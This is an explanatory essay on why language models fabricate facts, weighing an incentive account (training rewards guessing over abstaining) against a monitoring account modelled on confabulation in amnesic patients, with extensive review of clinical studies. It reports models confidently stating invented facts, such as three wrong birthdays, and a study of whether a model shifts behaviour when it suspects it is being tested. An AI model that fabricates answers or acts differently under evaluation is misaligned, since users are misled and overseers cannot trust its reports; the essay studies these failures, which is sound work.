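# Why language models fabricate: rewarded guessing or failed monitoring of retrieval

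## The two explanations and what each predicts

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they answer some with made-up dates, names and titles that read just like correct answers. People usually call this hallucination, though they also use that word for miscounted letters and garbled summaries. Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific, false statement that a model produces as if it were known fact.

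In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to respond with a day and month only if it knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Given the instruction, the model should have said "I don't know" or nothing.

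The incentive account holds that models fabricate because training and grading reward answering over abstaining (saying "I don't know", for example). The monitoring account holds that models fabricate because they do not check whether they really retrieved an answer, or check but do not act on the result. This account draws on the neuropsychology of confabulation, in which patients produce false memories without intending to deceive. Some clinical theories trace confabulation to a failure to check what a memory search returns.

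*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) also lists as possible explanations a proof that no computable model can be right on every input and the finding that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. The proof doesn't explain why a model answers when it could decline, and the raters' preference looks like another badly chosen reward.

### Training, abstention and confidence

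Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters until it assigns high probability to the text in a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent.

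How often a model abstains depends on the scoring. A binary reward gives credit for a correct answer and scores abstentions and errors the same. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such a reward, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. A ternary reward scores a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. Graders can also state the penalty for errors in the prompt as a confidence target, and the model should answer if its probability of being right is above the target and abstain if it is below. For a target of 90 percent, the scheme of Kalai and colleagues deducts nine points for an error and gives one point for a correct answer.

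To follow such a target, a model needs some measure of how sure it is, and that measure can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so 60 percent of the answers given with 60 percent confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates individual right answers from wrong ones. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes an imaginary person who assigns 50 percent to every answer and gets half of them right. This person has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because giving every answer the same number doesn't help in choosing which ones to withhold. Someone who gives 41 percent to every correct answer and 40 percent to every wrong one has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration.

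Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct afterwards. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, rescale their models' confidences before using them, and note that this kind of calibration does not change the AUROC because it keeps the confidences in the same order. Discrimination matters more for fabrication, because a model has to decide which questions to answer and which to decline.

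### Two versions of the incentive account

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff on written exams, and describe the models as always in "test-taking" mode. This comparison conflates two different claims.

In the trained-habit version, training has selected a disposition to answer, which now operates without weighing gains and losses. The model need not represent a grader. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning that scores only outcomes, and gives no reward for abstaining, selects against declining to answer across everything the model trains on. Its best example is that training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made models hallucinate more when using software tools. This would be odd if training taught only the skill it targets. The paper's explanation is that the model learned to always produce a number. By the same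 logic, a model asked for a birthday would produce a date whether or not it knew the answer.

In the payoff-weighing version, the model represents in some form the chance that its answer is right and the penalty for an error, and it answers when a guess has the better expected payoff. Changing the rewards or penalties should then change its behaviour without retraining. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes a small test of this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model was given the same arithmetic and calendar problems under two prompts, one promising praise for confident, concise answers and the other for hedging when uncertain. In 24 runs with each prompt, the model hedged once when the prompt praised confidence and three or four times when it praised caution. It made eight confident errors under the first prompt and four under the second. These numbers are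 tiny, and a model that merely matched the tone of its prompt could produce them too.

### Monitoring, control and three ways to fail

The monitoring account takes its vocabulary from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide a cognitive system into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops what the object level does. A system can have one without the other. For example, they describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about the system but cannot control it.

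In their account, roughly, a person asked a question first has a quick feeling of knowing or not knowing, which determines whether they search memory at all. If the search turns up a candidate, the person compares their confidence in it with a threshold, then either gives the answer or keeps searching. Rewards and penalties may shift the threshold. Marijuana apparently shifts it too, since it makes people give more wrong answers without changing how likely they are to recall the right one.

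*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) applies the scheme to AI systems. Its list of monitoring abilities includes noticing errors, estimating the chance of being right, and judging where a piece of information came from. The last is closest to the clinical idea of confabulation, since a confabulating patient mistakes an invention for a memory. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition, and many papers use the word for a model that just reviews and revises its output.

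In the no-signal version of the monitoring account, nothing in the model distinguishes a fact it has stored from one it is making up. *Position* (2026) takes this view in arguing that AI needs something like the explicit memory of the hippocampus. According to the essay, language models keep no record of the episodes in which they learned things, so they lack what they would need to tell knowledge from ignorance, and we should expect them to fabricate.

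In the false-signal version, the model has a signal that it knows something, but the signal is sometimes wrong. People have the same problem. Nelson and Narens mention someone who feels they know Australia's capital because they have incorrectly retrieved Sydney. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) proposes a similar mechanism for models. Some fabrications have no basis in anything the model learned, while others come from a strong but misleading association. The paper finds that internal activity during the second kind largely overlaps with activity during correct recall. The signal indicates that the model is drawing on something it learned, whether or not the result is true. Kalai is a much-published computer scientist, so the name alone might trigger a signal that normally accompanies well-documented people.

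In the unused-signal version, as with Nelson and Narens's spy, the model forms a correct signal of ignorance, but the signal has no effect on whether it answers. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) makes this claim and proposes an outer program that asks the model for a feeling-of-knowing judgment before each problem, then uses these judgments to direct further attempts. The approach rests on the principle that monitoring is useful only when it is linked to control. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found a comparable gap using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations. On arithmetic problems, the probe could detect whether the model needed a tool for most models, but those same models still often made the wrong decision about using one.

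The three birthdays fit this last idea fairly well. A stored date would probably have come back the same each time, so the variation was evidence that the model had no date to retrieve. Anyone who asked three times could see that evidence, but a single run of the model may not have had access to it.

### How both accounts can be true

The incentive account concerns how models learned to fabricate, and the monitoring account concerns which step fails when they do. Both can be true of the same wrong answer. A student may have learned over years of exams never to leave a blank, and may also fail to notice that their answer to question 14 is a guess. Training could even cause the monitoring failure. If it never rewards a model for distinguishing knowledge from guesswork, it creates no pressure to develop a signal of ignorance or to connect an existing one to the decision to answer.

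The model that Koriat and Goldsmith built for human memory makes the relation more exact. Memory delivers a best candidate answer, together with an assessed probability that it is correct. The person sets a criterion according to the payoffs and volunteers the answer if the assessed probability reaches the criterion. Three quantities can then vary independently:

- monitoring effectiveness, or how well the assessed probability separates right candidates from wrong ones;
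- control sensitivity, or how far the decision follows the assessed probability at all;
- the response criterion, or how high the bar is.

The no-signal and false-signal versions concern monitoring effectiveness, and the unused-signal version concerns control sensitivity. The incentive account is most naturally a claim about the criterion.

A model that answers every question may have a criterion of zero because training under a binary reward drove it there. It may instead have a control sensitivity of zero, so that the assessed probability doesn't affect whether it answers. The output is the same in both cases, and a probe would find a good internal signal in both, even though the model gives many wrong answers.

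The two cases are easy to confuse. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught 45.1 percent of the hazards. The paper treats the 53-point difference as a gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior, but an AUROC and a detection rate measure different things. A system that separated the cases almost perfectly and always acted on its signal would also miss half the hazards if its threshold for raising the alarm were high enough.

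Behaviour under one fixed set of instructions has the same weakness. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) had 20 models answer questions and then choose to keep or withdraw each answer. Five models kept nearly everything, right or wrong. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring, or with a criterion near zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by 39 percentage points, so the signal does affect the decision in some models. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found that the rate at which models committed to answers on unknowable questions ranged from 0 to 100 percent and did not track capability. A model's readiness to answer seems to be a policy largely independent of its ability.

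Changing the penalty for errors should help to separate a low criterion from a broken link. If the penalty rises, a model with a low criterion and a working link should first stop giving its least certain answers. A model with a broken link should carry on as before, or become more cautious about all its answers. The trained-habit version undermines this test, because a habit that ignores the current penalty amounts to a broken link. That version describes how the mechanism in the unused-signal version arose, so there may be no experiment on a finished model that favours one over the other, and only the training record could do so.

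Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence in an answer was unrelated to whether it was correct. Raising the confidence required to answer made this person withhold more correct answers without improving the accuracy of the rest. When confidence was well calibrated and spread evenly over the scale, accuracy rose steadily from 50 percent as the required confidence increased. A penalty for errors can therefore make a model say "I don't know" more often without making its remaining answers more reliable.

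### Predictions

The five versions, each taken alone and in strong form, predict different results for five kinds of experiment. Steering, in the last column, means changing a model's activations while it runs to see how its behaviour changes.

| Version | Training rewards abstention over errors | Prompt states a penalty for errors | Test of a base model | Probe of activations | Steering of the internal signal |
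|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained habit | Fabrication falls as a new habit forms | Little change | False statements occur, with a weaker pull towards always answering | No firm prediction | Little change |
| Payoff-weighing | Fabrication falls, though a new prompt should do as well | Abstention rises at once, least certain answers first | Stated penalties have little effect | An estimate of being right, perhaps also of the stakes | Lower confidence brings abstention, more so under a high penalty |
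| No signal | Abstention spreads over right and wrong answers alike | Blanket caution or no change | The same inability | AUROC near 0.5 | No specific signal to alter |
| False signal | Fabrication falls except where the false signal is strong | The same exception | False signal probably present already | Fabrications that resemble recall go undetected | Suppressing the signal brings abstention; adding it brings fabrication |
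| Unused signal | Fabrication falls selectively once training connects the signal | Little change while the link is missing | Depends on whether post-training broke the link | AUROC well above 0.5 on questions the model gets wrong | Little change unless the intervention also restores the link |

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements for statistical reasons, before any grader has rewarded a guess, so fabrication in a base model does not refute the incentive account. That account does require models to answer more readily as post-training proceeds. The same paper reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A calibration plot cannot show whether reinforcement learning distorted the model's internal confidence signal or changed how the model turns an intact signal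 into an answer.

Probe results depend on which signal the probe is meant to detect. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes a signal that the question has an answer from a signal that the model's own answer is correct. Kalai has a birthday, so a model could have a perfect signal that the question is answerable and no signal that its answer, 15 June, was wrong.

A single version also may not explain every fabrication. The same model could have a false signal about a famous name and no signal about an obscure one, and an experiment that mixed both kinds of question would produce an average that describes neither.

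## Patient studies that look for a motive behind confabulation

The monitoring account is modeled on patients who confabulate, but the oldest explanation of their confabulation is closer to the incentive account. According to that explanation, patients invent answers because they would be embarrassed to admit they don't know. If that is right, these patients are poor evidence that false answers come from a failure to check retrieved memories.

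### One patient and several kinds of confabulation

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man who admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. He had Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) damages the brain and causes severe amnesia, often with other abilities largely intact. It was August in the early 2000s, but C said that it was December 1976 and that he was 42. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, a job he had held 30 years earlier.

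Nothing suggests that C meant to deceive anyone, and much of what he said had once been true, as is common in confabulation. *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2017) sorted the confabulations of 13 patients by content. In the first round of testing, 37 percent were habits or repeated events that the patient took for one particular event, and another 19 percent were real events in the wrong time or place. Fewer than 2 percent were bizarre.

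In 1987 Kopelman proposed dividing confabulations into provoked ones, which come in response to a question or a memory test, and spontaneous ones. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) applied this distinction to 16 amnesic patients in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*. They counted false words that patients added when recalling a word list as provoked confabulations, and they called a patient a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient had ever acted on a confabulation. A 58-year-old woman added no false words, but one morning she got up, packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that her little boy had not had his food. Her children were all adults. A 42-year-old woman added 37 false words, where healthy people add about one, but never confabulated in conversation.

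These labels are hard to apply, because an examiner can never be sure that nothing prompted a remark. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates false words in memory tests from other confabulations and divides the rest mainly by behaviour. Momentary confabulations are false memories that a patient states, usually in reply to a question. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, the patient also acts on the false memories and is disoriented. Ten of the 29 amnesic patients in the study met this second definition. Five kept trying to leave the ward to go to work, and one believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. A language model's invented birthday most resembles a momentary confabulation.

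### Embarrassment and questions nobody could answer

The German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described momentary confabulations in 1901 and soon afterwards named them after embarrassment. He thought that patients produced them to cover a gap in memory. A case in Fotopoulou's doctoral thesis, *Confabulation* (2005), shows why a clinician might think so. Larry, a stroke patient, followed her to the door of the ward until a nurse reminded him that he could not leave. He looked perplexed and embarrassed, then began a long monologue of muddled memories about work and holidays. In 2000, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual still defined confabulation as filling gaps in memory.

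Arnold Pick, another early psychiatrist, suggested in 1921 that the brain fills holes in memory automatically, much as it fills the blind spot in vision. A patient who filled every gap would fit this idea as well as Bonhoeffer's, but Pick's involves no embarrassment or other motive.

Both ideas suggest that patients should confabulate when an examiner asks questions chosen to be unanswerable. Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery tests this with 30 of its 165 questions, to which healthy people answer "I don't know". Half concern general facts, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living, and half concern the patient's own past, such as what the patient did on 13 March 1985. Dalla Barba and colleagues gave the battery twice, about a year apart, to 13 patients who all confabulated on at least 40 percent of ordinary questions about their past. The patients produced 471 confabulations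 in the first round, or about 36 each. But on the unanswerable questions, where "I don't know" counted as correct, they did about as well as on questions about facts such as their age and address, the best of their other categories.

Schnider and colleagues used a different test, a questionnaire that mixed 15 questions about real things with 15 about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Confabulating patients showed no greater tendency to answer the fake questions. Nahum and colleagues later gave a similar list to 25 patients, who on average answered 0.6 of the 15 fake questions and said "I don't know" to the rest. Twenty of them never answered a fake question. The same study also used questions like Dalla Barba's, and confabulated answers to the unanswerable ones were too rare to analyse.

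Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) argue in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* that results like these refute the idea that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory. If patients had a general urge to fill gaps, they would confabulate wherever their memory is poor, and certainly where there is nothing to remember. Instead, they confabulate about some things and readily admit ignorance of others.

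This rules out an indiscriminate urge, but it is weaker evidence against Bonhoeffer's embarrassment hypothesis, because forgetting 13 March 1985 embarrasses nobody. A patient who can't say what he did yesterday, or whether his mother is alive, has much more reason to be embarrassed. A fair test would ask the same question but make it more embarrassing not to know the answer. Schnider and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment by Mercer and colleagues that came close to this. Mercer's team asked patients very hard questions and noted which ones the patients said they didn't know. In a second session, the team asked those questions again and told each patient that he had answered the first time but that the examiner had forgotten to write the answer down. The number of questions patients then answered did not correlate with how much they confabulated.

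Some patients do confabulate answers to impossible questions. C did so unusually often when the questions were about his own past, as did AB, an earlier patient of Kopelman's. Another patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, LM, consistently confabulated answers to such questions, which is unusual even among confabulators. One of C's answers was that he had been working as an aircraft technician the year before. He took this from his own life, so it looks more like a real memory that came to mind at the wrong time than an invention to hide that he had no answer.

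That may explain the whole pattern. In the terms that Koriat and Goldsmith use for human memory, a response criterion near zero would let through any answer, including a guess about Princess Lolita. Most patients answer when an old routine supplies a candidate and decline to guess when nothing comes to mind. These patients do have a criterion for answering, but their false memories meet it. Of the versions of the two accounts, this is closest to the false-signal version.

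### Schnider's narrower verdict

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, accepts that gap-filling accounts for some momentary confabulations but denies that it explains the ones patients act on. He attributes those to a failure of reality filtering, an early check on whether a memory concerns the present. Two of his cases count against gap-filling as an explanation for these, because neither patient had an awkward question to avoid. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a brain aneurysm burst, was convinced that she worked there and repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with an inflamed brain searched desperately for her files because she believed that a court was expecting her.

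The statistical evidence for the verdict is weaker than the cases. The main evidence that gap-filling contributes to momentary confabulation is a correlation in the study by Nahum and colleagues. Among the 15 patients who took both questionnaires, those who answered more fake questions also confabulated more on Dalla Barba's questionnaire (a correlation of 0.69). But most of this correlation comes from one man, who told bizarre stories of spy missions and had the highest score on both questionnaires. Without him, the correlation falls to about 0.3, based on the patient scores listed in the paper.

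The other half of the verdict has a similar problem. The same study found no significant difference in answers to fake questions between patients who acted on their confabulations and the rest. If we again leave out the man with the spy stories, three of the seven who acted on them and took the test answered at least one fake question, compared with one of the 17 others. That difference could easily be chance, but the counts are too small to show that acting on confabulations is unrelated to gap-filling. The tendency to fill gaps was weak in both groups, and none of these 24 patients answered more than four of the 15 fake questions.

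### The motivational account

Patients may have motives for confabulating other than saving face in front of a doctor. Conway and Tacchi proposed in 1996 that confabulations can serve a patient's wishes about his own life, and Fotopoulou, Conway and Solms developed the idea. In the later version, damage to the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes, or to their connections, releases emotional associations that a healthy brain would hold back, so memories that suit the patient come out too easily.

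Several of the patients in Fotopoulou's thesis fit this description. After his outburst, Larry sat down to lunch and said that the hotel was not bad. Another patient, Harry, said that the president of the United States had visited his office and discussed golf with him. Harry said it mattered to him that he had talked to the president as an equal.

The thesis tested the idea on 13 patients with severe confabulation. It compared them with amnesic patients and patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate, and with healthy people. Fotopoulou reports three group experiments:

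- The first examined the emotional tone of spontaneous confabulations, and found a positive bias in patients with damage on both sides of the brain.
- The second was a recognition test in which patients could mistake events with no bearing on their current lives for relevant ones. The positive bias appeared here as well, over and above the patients' general confusion about time and about what had really happened.
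- The third asked people to recall emotional stories, some about themselves and some about others. Confabulating patients distorted the stories in self-serving ways that neither amnesia nor poor executive function (planning and mental control) could explain.

Fotopoulou, Conway and Solms published a recognition experiment in 2007 and described confabulation in the paper's title as "motivated reality monitoring". Two papers followed in 2008, one on whether the content of confabulation is positive and one on self-serving recall of stories. Alkathiri and colleagues reported a positive bias in false recall and recognition in 2015.

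The first experiment is the easiest to explain without any motive. A patient in hospital who fills in yesterday with old routines will describe himself as healthy, employed and at home. This might reflect only habit, the most common source of confabulations, rather than wishful thinking. Comparing him with patients who don't confabulate can't show which explanation is right, since they have no confabulations to rate. Asking patients to recall a story avoids much of this problem. Everyone hears the same story, the experimenter knows what it contained, and it has little to do with the patient's daily routines. If patients improve stories about themselves more than stories about other people, a general liking for cheerful content can't be the reason, which makes this the best evidence for the motivational account.

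Many confabulations are unpleasant, which counts against this account. In 2010, Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman documented confabulations with dark content in a paper whose title calls confabulations emotionally charged, "but not always for the best". In the thesis, a woman called Dora, who had dreamt about rats the previous week, insisted that rats had been in her room the day before. A man called Tony remembered his brain exploding during his stroke and his daughter picking up the pieces with tweezers. One of the two patients whom Fotopoulou studied individually had paranoid confabulations.

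She replies that confabulations follow the values and goals patients had before their illness, and these need not produce pleasant stories. That may be true, but it makes the account much harder to test. If a visit from the president and a plague of rats can both count as motivated, researchers need a measure of what a patient wants that doesn't depend on his confabulations.

Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether positive emotion affects reality filtering, one of the mechanisms that may fail in confabulation. They showed 19 healthy volunteers the same neutral and pleasant photographs in two rounds and asked them to indicate only the pictures that had already appeared in the current round. Patients who confuse past and present make mistakes in the second round, because by then every picture is familiar.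 The volunteers correctly identified first appearances in that round 96.2 percent of the time for pleasant pictures and 96.7 percent for neutral ones. The electrical response that marks reality filtering, about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears, occurred equally for both.

This is a weak test of the motivational account, because a pleasant landscape doesn't involve a wish about oneself and people who are right 96 percent of the time have little room to show a bias. The study makes it less likely that pleasantness alone gets material past a healthy reality filter. It didn't test what happens when the filter is damaged and the memory concerns the patient's own marriage or career.

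### Whether motive affects content or occurrence

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Schnider allows that motive may explain what patients' false ideas are about, and perhaps why they talk about them. Liverani and colleagues leave the same possibility open. Fotopoulou hypothesized that the content of confabulation is motivated, and her explanation starts from brain damage. On this reading, damage determines whether patients confabulate and motive affects what they say.

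One way to test this is to compare amnesic patients who confabulate with amnesic patients who don't. Both groups have gaps in memory, are in hospital, and have reason to wish things were otherwise. A motive they share can't explain why only one group confabulates. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the two measures that best identified the patients who acted on their confabulations were how well they recalled a word list after a delay and how often they stuck with a prediction that had just failed. Neither is a measure of motive, so the result supports the division between content and occurrence. However, the study did not measure how much each patient wanted to avoid embarrassment or improve their situation, so it could not have found a difference in those motives.

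The division works less well for individual answers. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, retells the case of a man it calls Henry, who had been married for 30 years and had four children but said he had been married for four months. When his questioner asked how he could have four children after four months, Henry replied that they were adopted. *Stranger than Fiction* distinguishes between these two false answers. The first looks like a memory error, but the second might never have occurred without the pressure to make sense of the first. A motive could also affect the outcome when a patient is half-checking a doubtful memory, so that he accepts a flattering one and rejects an unflattering one. In both cases, motive would help determine whether someone whose memory is already failing produces a particular confabulation.

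The incentive account of language models concerns whether false answers occur at all, and these studies give little support to a comparable claim about patients. But the comparison applies only to the payoff-weighing version of the account, since a patient might weigh embarrassment at the moment of answering. The trained-habit version depends on training, and none of these experiments trained patients to answer or to abstain.

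Small groups of patients can refute a general claim. In the 2012 study, seven patients who acted on their confabulations took the fake-question test, and four of them answered none of the fake questions, which shows that confabulation doesn't require a general habit of filling gaps. But such groups can't establish what share of confabulations has a motive. The patients came mostly from specialist hospital units, and several studies selected them for severe amnesia or confabulation. Selecting severe confabulators is a sensible way to study what people confabulate about, but it can't show whether a strong wish makes confabulation more likely, because everyone in the group already confabulates. To find out, researchers would have to measure the wishes of newly amnesic patients before knowing which of them will confabulate.

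## Patient experiments on failed memory monitoring

If motive mostly affects what patients confabulate about, something else has to explain why only some amnesic patients confabulate. Research groups in Toronto and Geneva both think that confabulating patients have lost a check that normally rejects wrong memories before people state them or act on them. The Toronto group thinks this check tests whether a memory fits the question, while the Geneva group thinks it tests whether the memory concerns the present.

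### The steps of strategic retrieval

The Toronto account comes mainly from the psychologist Morris Moscovitch, and it starts from a difference between two ways of remembering. A song on the radio can bring back a party with no effort at all. But someone who has to say where they spent New Year's Eve six years ago will probably have to work it out. Moscovitch calls the effortful kind strategic retrieval, and he includes in it both the search of memory and the checking of what the search returns. For the New Year's Eve question, the steps are roughly these:

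1. The question brings nothing back by itself, so the person makes a better cue out of what they know about that year, such as where they were living.
2. They search with this cue, and narrow or change it if nothing comes.
3. A cue that fits something in memory brings it back automatically. The person cannot choose what comes back.
4. Almost at once, and before any conscious thought, the memory seems right or wrong for the question. This is the feeling of rightness.
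5. If there is doubt, the person deliberately compares the memory with other things they know. They may realise that a friend who appears in it had already moved to Canada by then, and start again with a new cue.

Healthy people also recover wrong memories, because a poor cue can easily fit the wrong party, but they reject most of them at steps 4 and 5. A confabulating patient might fail at either step. A failure of the feeling of rightness could also prevent deliberate checking, because a patient whose false memory feels completely right has no reason to check it, even if he still can.

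Deliberate checking can also detect a problem without changing the patient's belief. Moscovitch's patient Henry said he had been married for four months and had adopted his four children. When the interviewer asked whether this sounded strange, Henry laughed and agreed that it was a little strange, but he still believed he had been married for four months. His case is close to the unused-signal version of the monitoring account, whereas a false memory that feels right fits the false-signal version.

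Patients confabulate about historical events, geography and fairy tales as well as their own lives, as Moscovitch (1995) notes in a list of the syndrome's features. This strengthens the comparison with language models, which have no personal past, although most studies of confabulation concern patients' own lives. The feeling of rightness may also have a counterpart, since some language models contain circuits that resemble a recognition check.

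### Lures that only confabulators accept

When a patient gives a false answer to an open question, the fault could lie in the cue, the search or the checking. In *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations*, Gilboa, Alain and colleagues (2006) tried to tell these apart in people who had had an aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, which lies beneath the frontal lobes. They compared four patients who were confabulating with eight who had had similar aneurysms but did not confabulate, and with 16 healthy people. The comparison with the eight is the important one, because they had been through much the same illness and treatment as the four.

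In their third experiment, the team minimized the demands of cueing and searching. People accepted or rejected details that the experimenters supplied, instead of producing memories themselves, and said how confident they were. Some were lures, or false details. Only the confabulating patients accepted implausible lures, and they did so with undiminished confidence.

A bad search can't easily explain this, because there was hardly any search to do. The wish to fill a gap can't easily explain it either, since "no" is a perfectly good answer to such a question. A patient who registered that a detail was wrong but accepted it anyway should have been at least a little less confident. These patients weren't, so their signal was probably wrong or missing. That favours the false-signal and no-signal versions over the unused-signal version, at least for these four people. Henry shows that other patients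 may differ, and stated confidence is an imperfect guide to what a brain has registered.

Kan and colleagues (2010), in *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation*, found the same pattern in general knowledge. Their test used a well-known trick, in which many healthy people accept the statement that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, although they know it was Noah. Moses is similar enough to Noah that people don't compare the name with what they know. Kan's team varied how similar the wrong name was to the right one, from closely related to unrelated.

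Everyone wrongly accepted names more often when they were more closely related. Patients, whether or not they confabulated, had more trouble than healthy people rejecting related names. But only the confabulators also accepted unrelated names unusually often.

Kan and colleagues explain this with two processes that check a memory after it comes to mind. One plausible interpretation is that a quick check is enough to reject a wildly wrong name, while telling Moses from Noah takes a slower, more careful one. On that reading, both groups of patients had a weak slow check, and the confabulators had also lost the quick one. If so, a weak slow check is not enough to make someone confabulate, because the other patients had one and did not confabulate.

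Closeness affected the confabulators' answers as it did everyone else's, so they were responding to the content and not just agreeing. A patient who said yes to everything would also accept unrelated names. The experiment also shows that a person can know a fact and still endorse a statement that contradicts it. Likewise, a language model that answers a direct question correctly may not use that knowledge to reject a false statement.

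### A filter for the present

Schnider, who leads the Geneva work, first asked why some patients confuse reality, leave the ward to go to work and defend their reasons for going. This question is narrower than why patients tell false stories. He attributes the confusion to a failure of reality filtering, which he tests for with the repeated picture task that Liverani and colleagues later adapted for their pleasant photographs.

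A sense of familiarity is enough to spot repeats in the first round of that task but useless in the second. Healthy people still find the second round easy and respond about as fast as in the first. Schnider reports that it was very difficult to devise a version that lowered their performance.

In 1999, Schnider and Ptak gave amnesic patients four rounds of a task in which they had to spot pictures that repeated within a round, with breaks of one, five and 30 minutes between rounds. The patients who confabulated spotted about as many true repeats as the other amnesic patients. But from round to round, they became more likely to insist wrongly that they had already seen a picture in the current round. The other amnesic patients and healthy people made few such errors. A general habit of saying yes would have produced the same errors in the first round, so it doesn't explain the rise.

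The errors were also closely associated with how disoriented a patient was about the date, the place and the situation. When Schnider's group followed patients over time, those who recovered the ability to do the task also stopped confabulating and recovered their sense of where they were.

One patient's result illustrates the difference between monitoring and a response criterion. He was so suspicious of the second round that he refused to call anything a repeat, and therefore had no false positives. The examiners repeated the task and told him that they would count his correct recognitions as well as his correct rejections. He then showed the usual pattern of a confabulator. The new scoring had shifted his criterion, but he could not tell the pictures apart any better than other confabulators could.

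Recordings of the brain's electrical activity suggest when the filter operates. In healthy people, every kind of picture in the task but one produces a negative potential over the front of the head after 200 to 300 milliseconds. The exception is the first time a picture appears in the second round, which is the kind confabulators get wrong. Activity associated with learning and recognition comes later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognises what the memory is.

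This would explain why the patients are so sure. People aren't aware of a check that runs before recognition, so a patient who loses it doesn't notice anything missing, and any memory that comes to mind seems to be about the present. Like the feeling of rightness, the filter is fast and unconscious. However, the recordings come from healthy people, and Schnider labels his diagram of what goes wrong in patients hypothetical.

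### Time or checking in general

The confabulators in the 2006 Toronto study failed Schnider's picture task, as he would expect. They also failed a task in which they had to reject pictures that closely resembled ones they had seen, which doesn't require judging whether a memory belongs to the present. Gilboa and colleagues also had people recount familiar stories, such as fairy tales, and events from their own lives, and the confabulators made errors in both. The team took these results as evidence that a more general check had failed and that confusion about time was one consequence.

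Schnider has three replies. First, the Toronto team chose patients with one kind of illness, regardless of how severe their amnesia was, while his own studies matched patients for severity. He accepts that the picture task may predict confusion poorly in a sample like Toronto's. Second, he says the two picture tasks involve different brain processes. Rejecting a lookalike produces an electrical signal in the same 200 to 300 millisecond window as the other task, but with the opposite polarity. Third, he never claimed to explain all confabulations. Only a fairly small share of patients who produce momentary confabulations have a faulty reality filter.

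The opposite polarity is good evidence that healthy brains handle the two tasks differently. It is weaker evidence about patients, because one lesion can easily damage two neighbouring processes. Schnider himself accepts that both may contribute in some patients.

Dalla Barba and La Corte also treat confabulation as a disorder of time, but they link a person's awareness of past, present and future to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. In an earlier paper, they claimed that very severe damage to the hippocampus protects people from confabulating. Schnider disputes this because some of his confabulating patients had maximal hippocampal damage. He agrees that confabulations often combine real events from different times, but complains that nobody has proposed an experiment that could test the theory.

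Confabulating patients are worse than other amnesic patients at comparing overlapping intervals of between 0.2 and 3 seconds. This doesn't clearly support a temporal account, because people with damage to the basal ganglia or cerebellum have a similar problem and don't confuse reality. Schnider says the meaning of the finding is still unclear.

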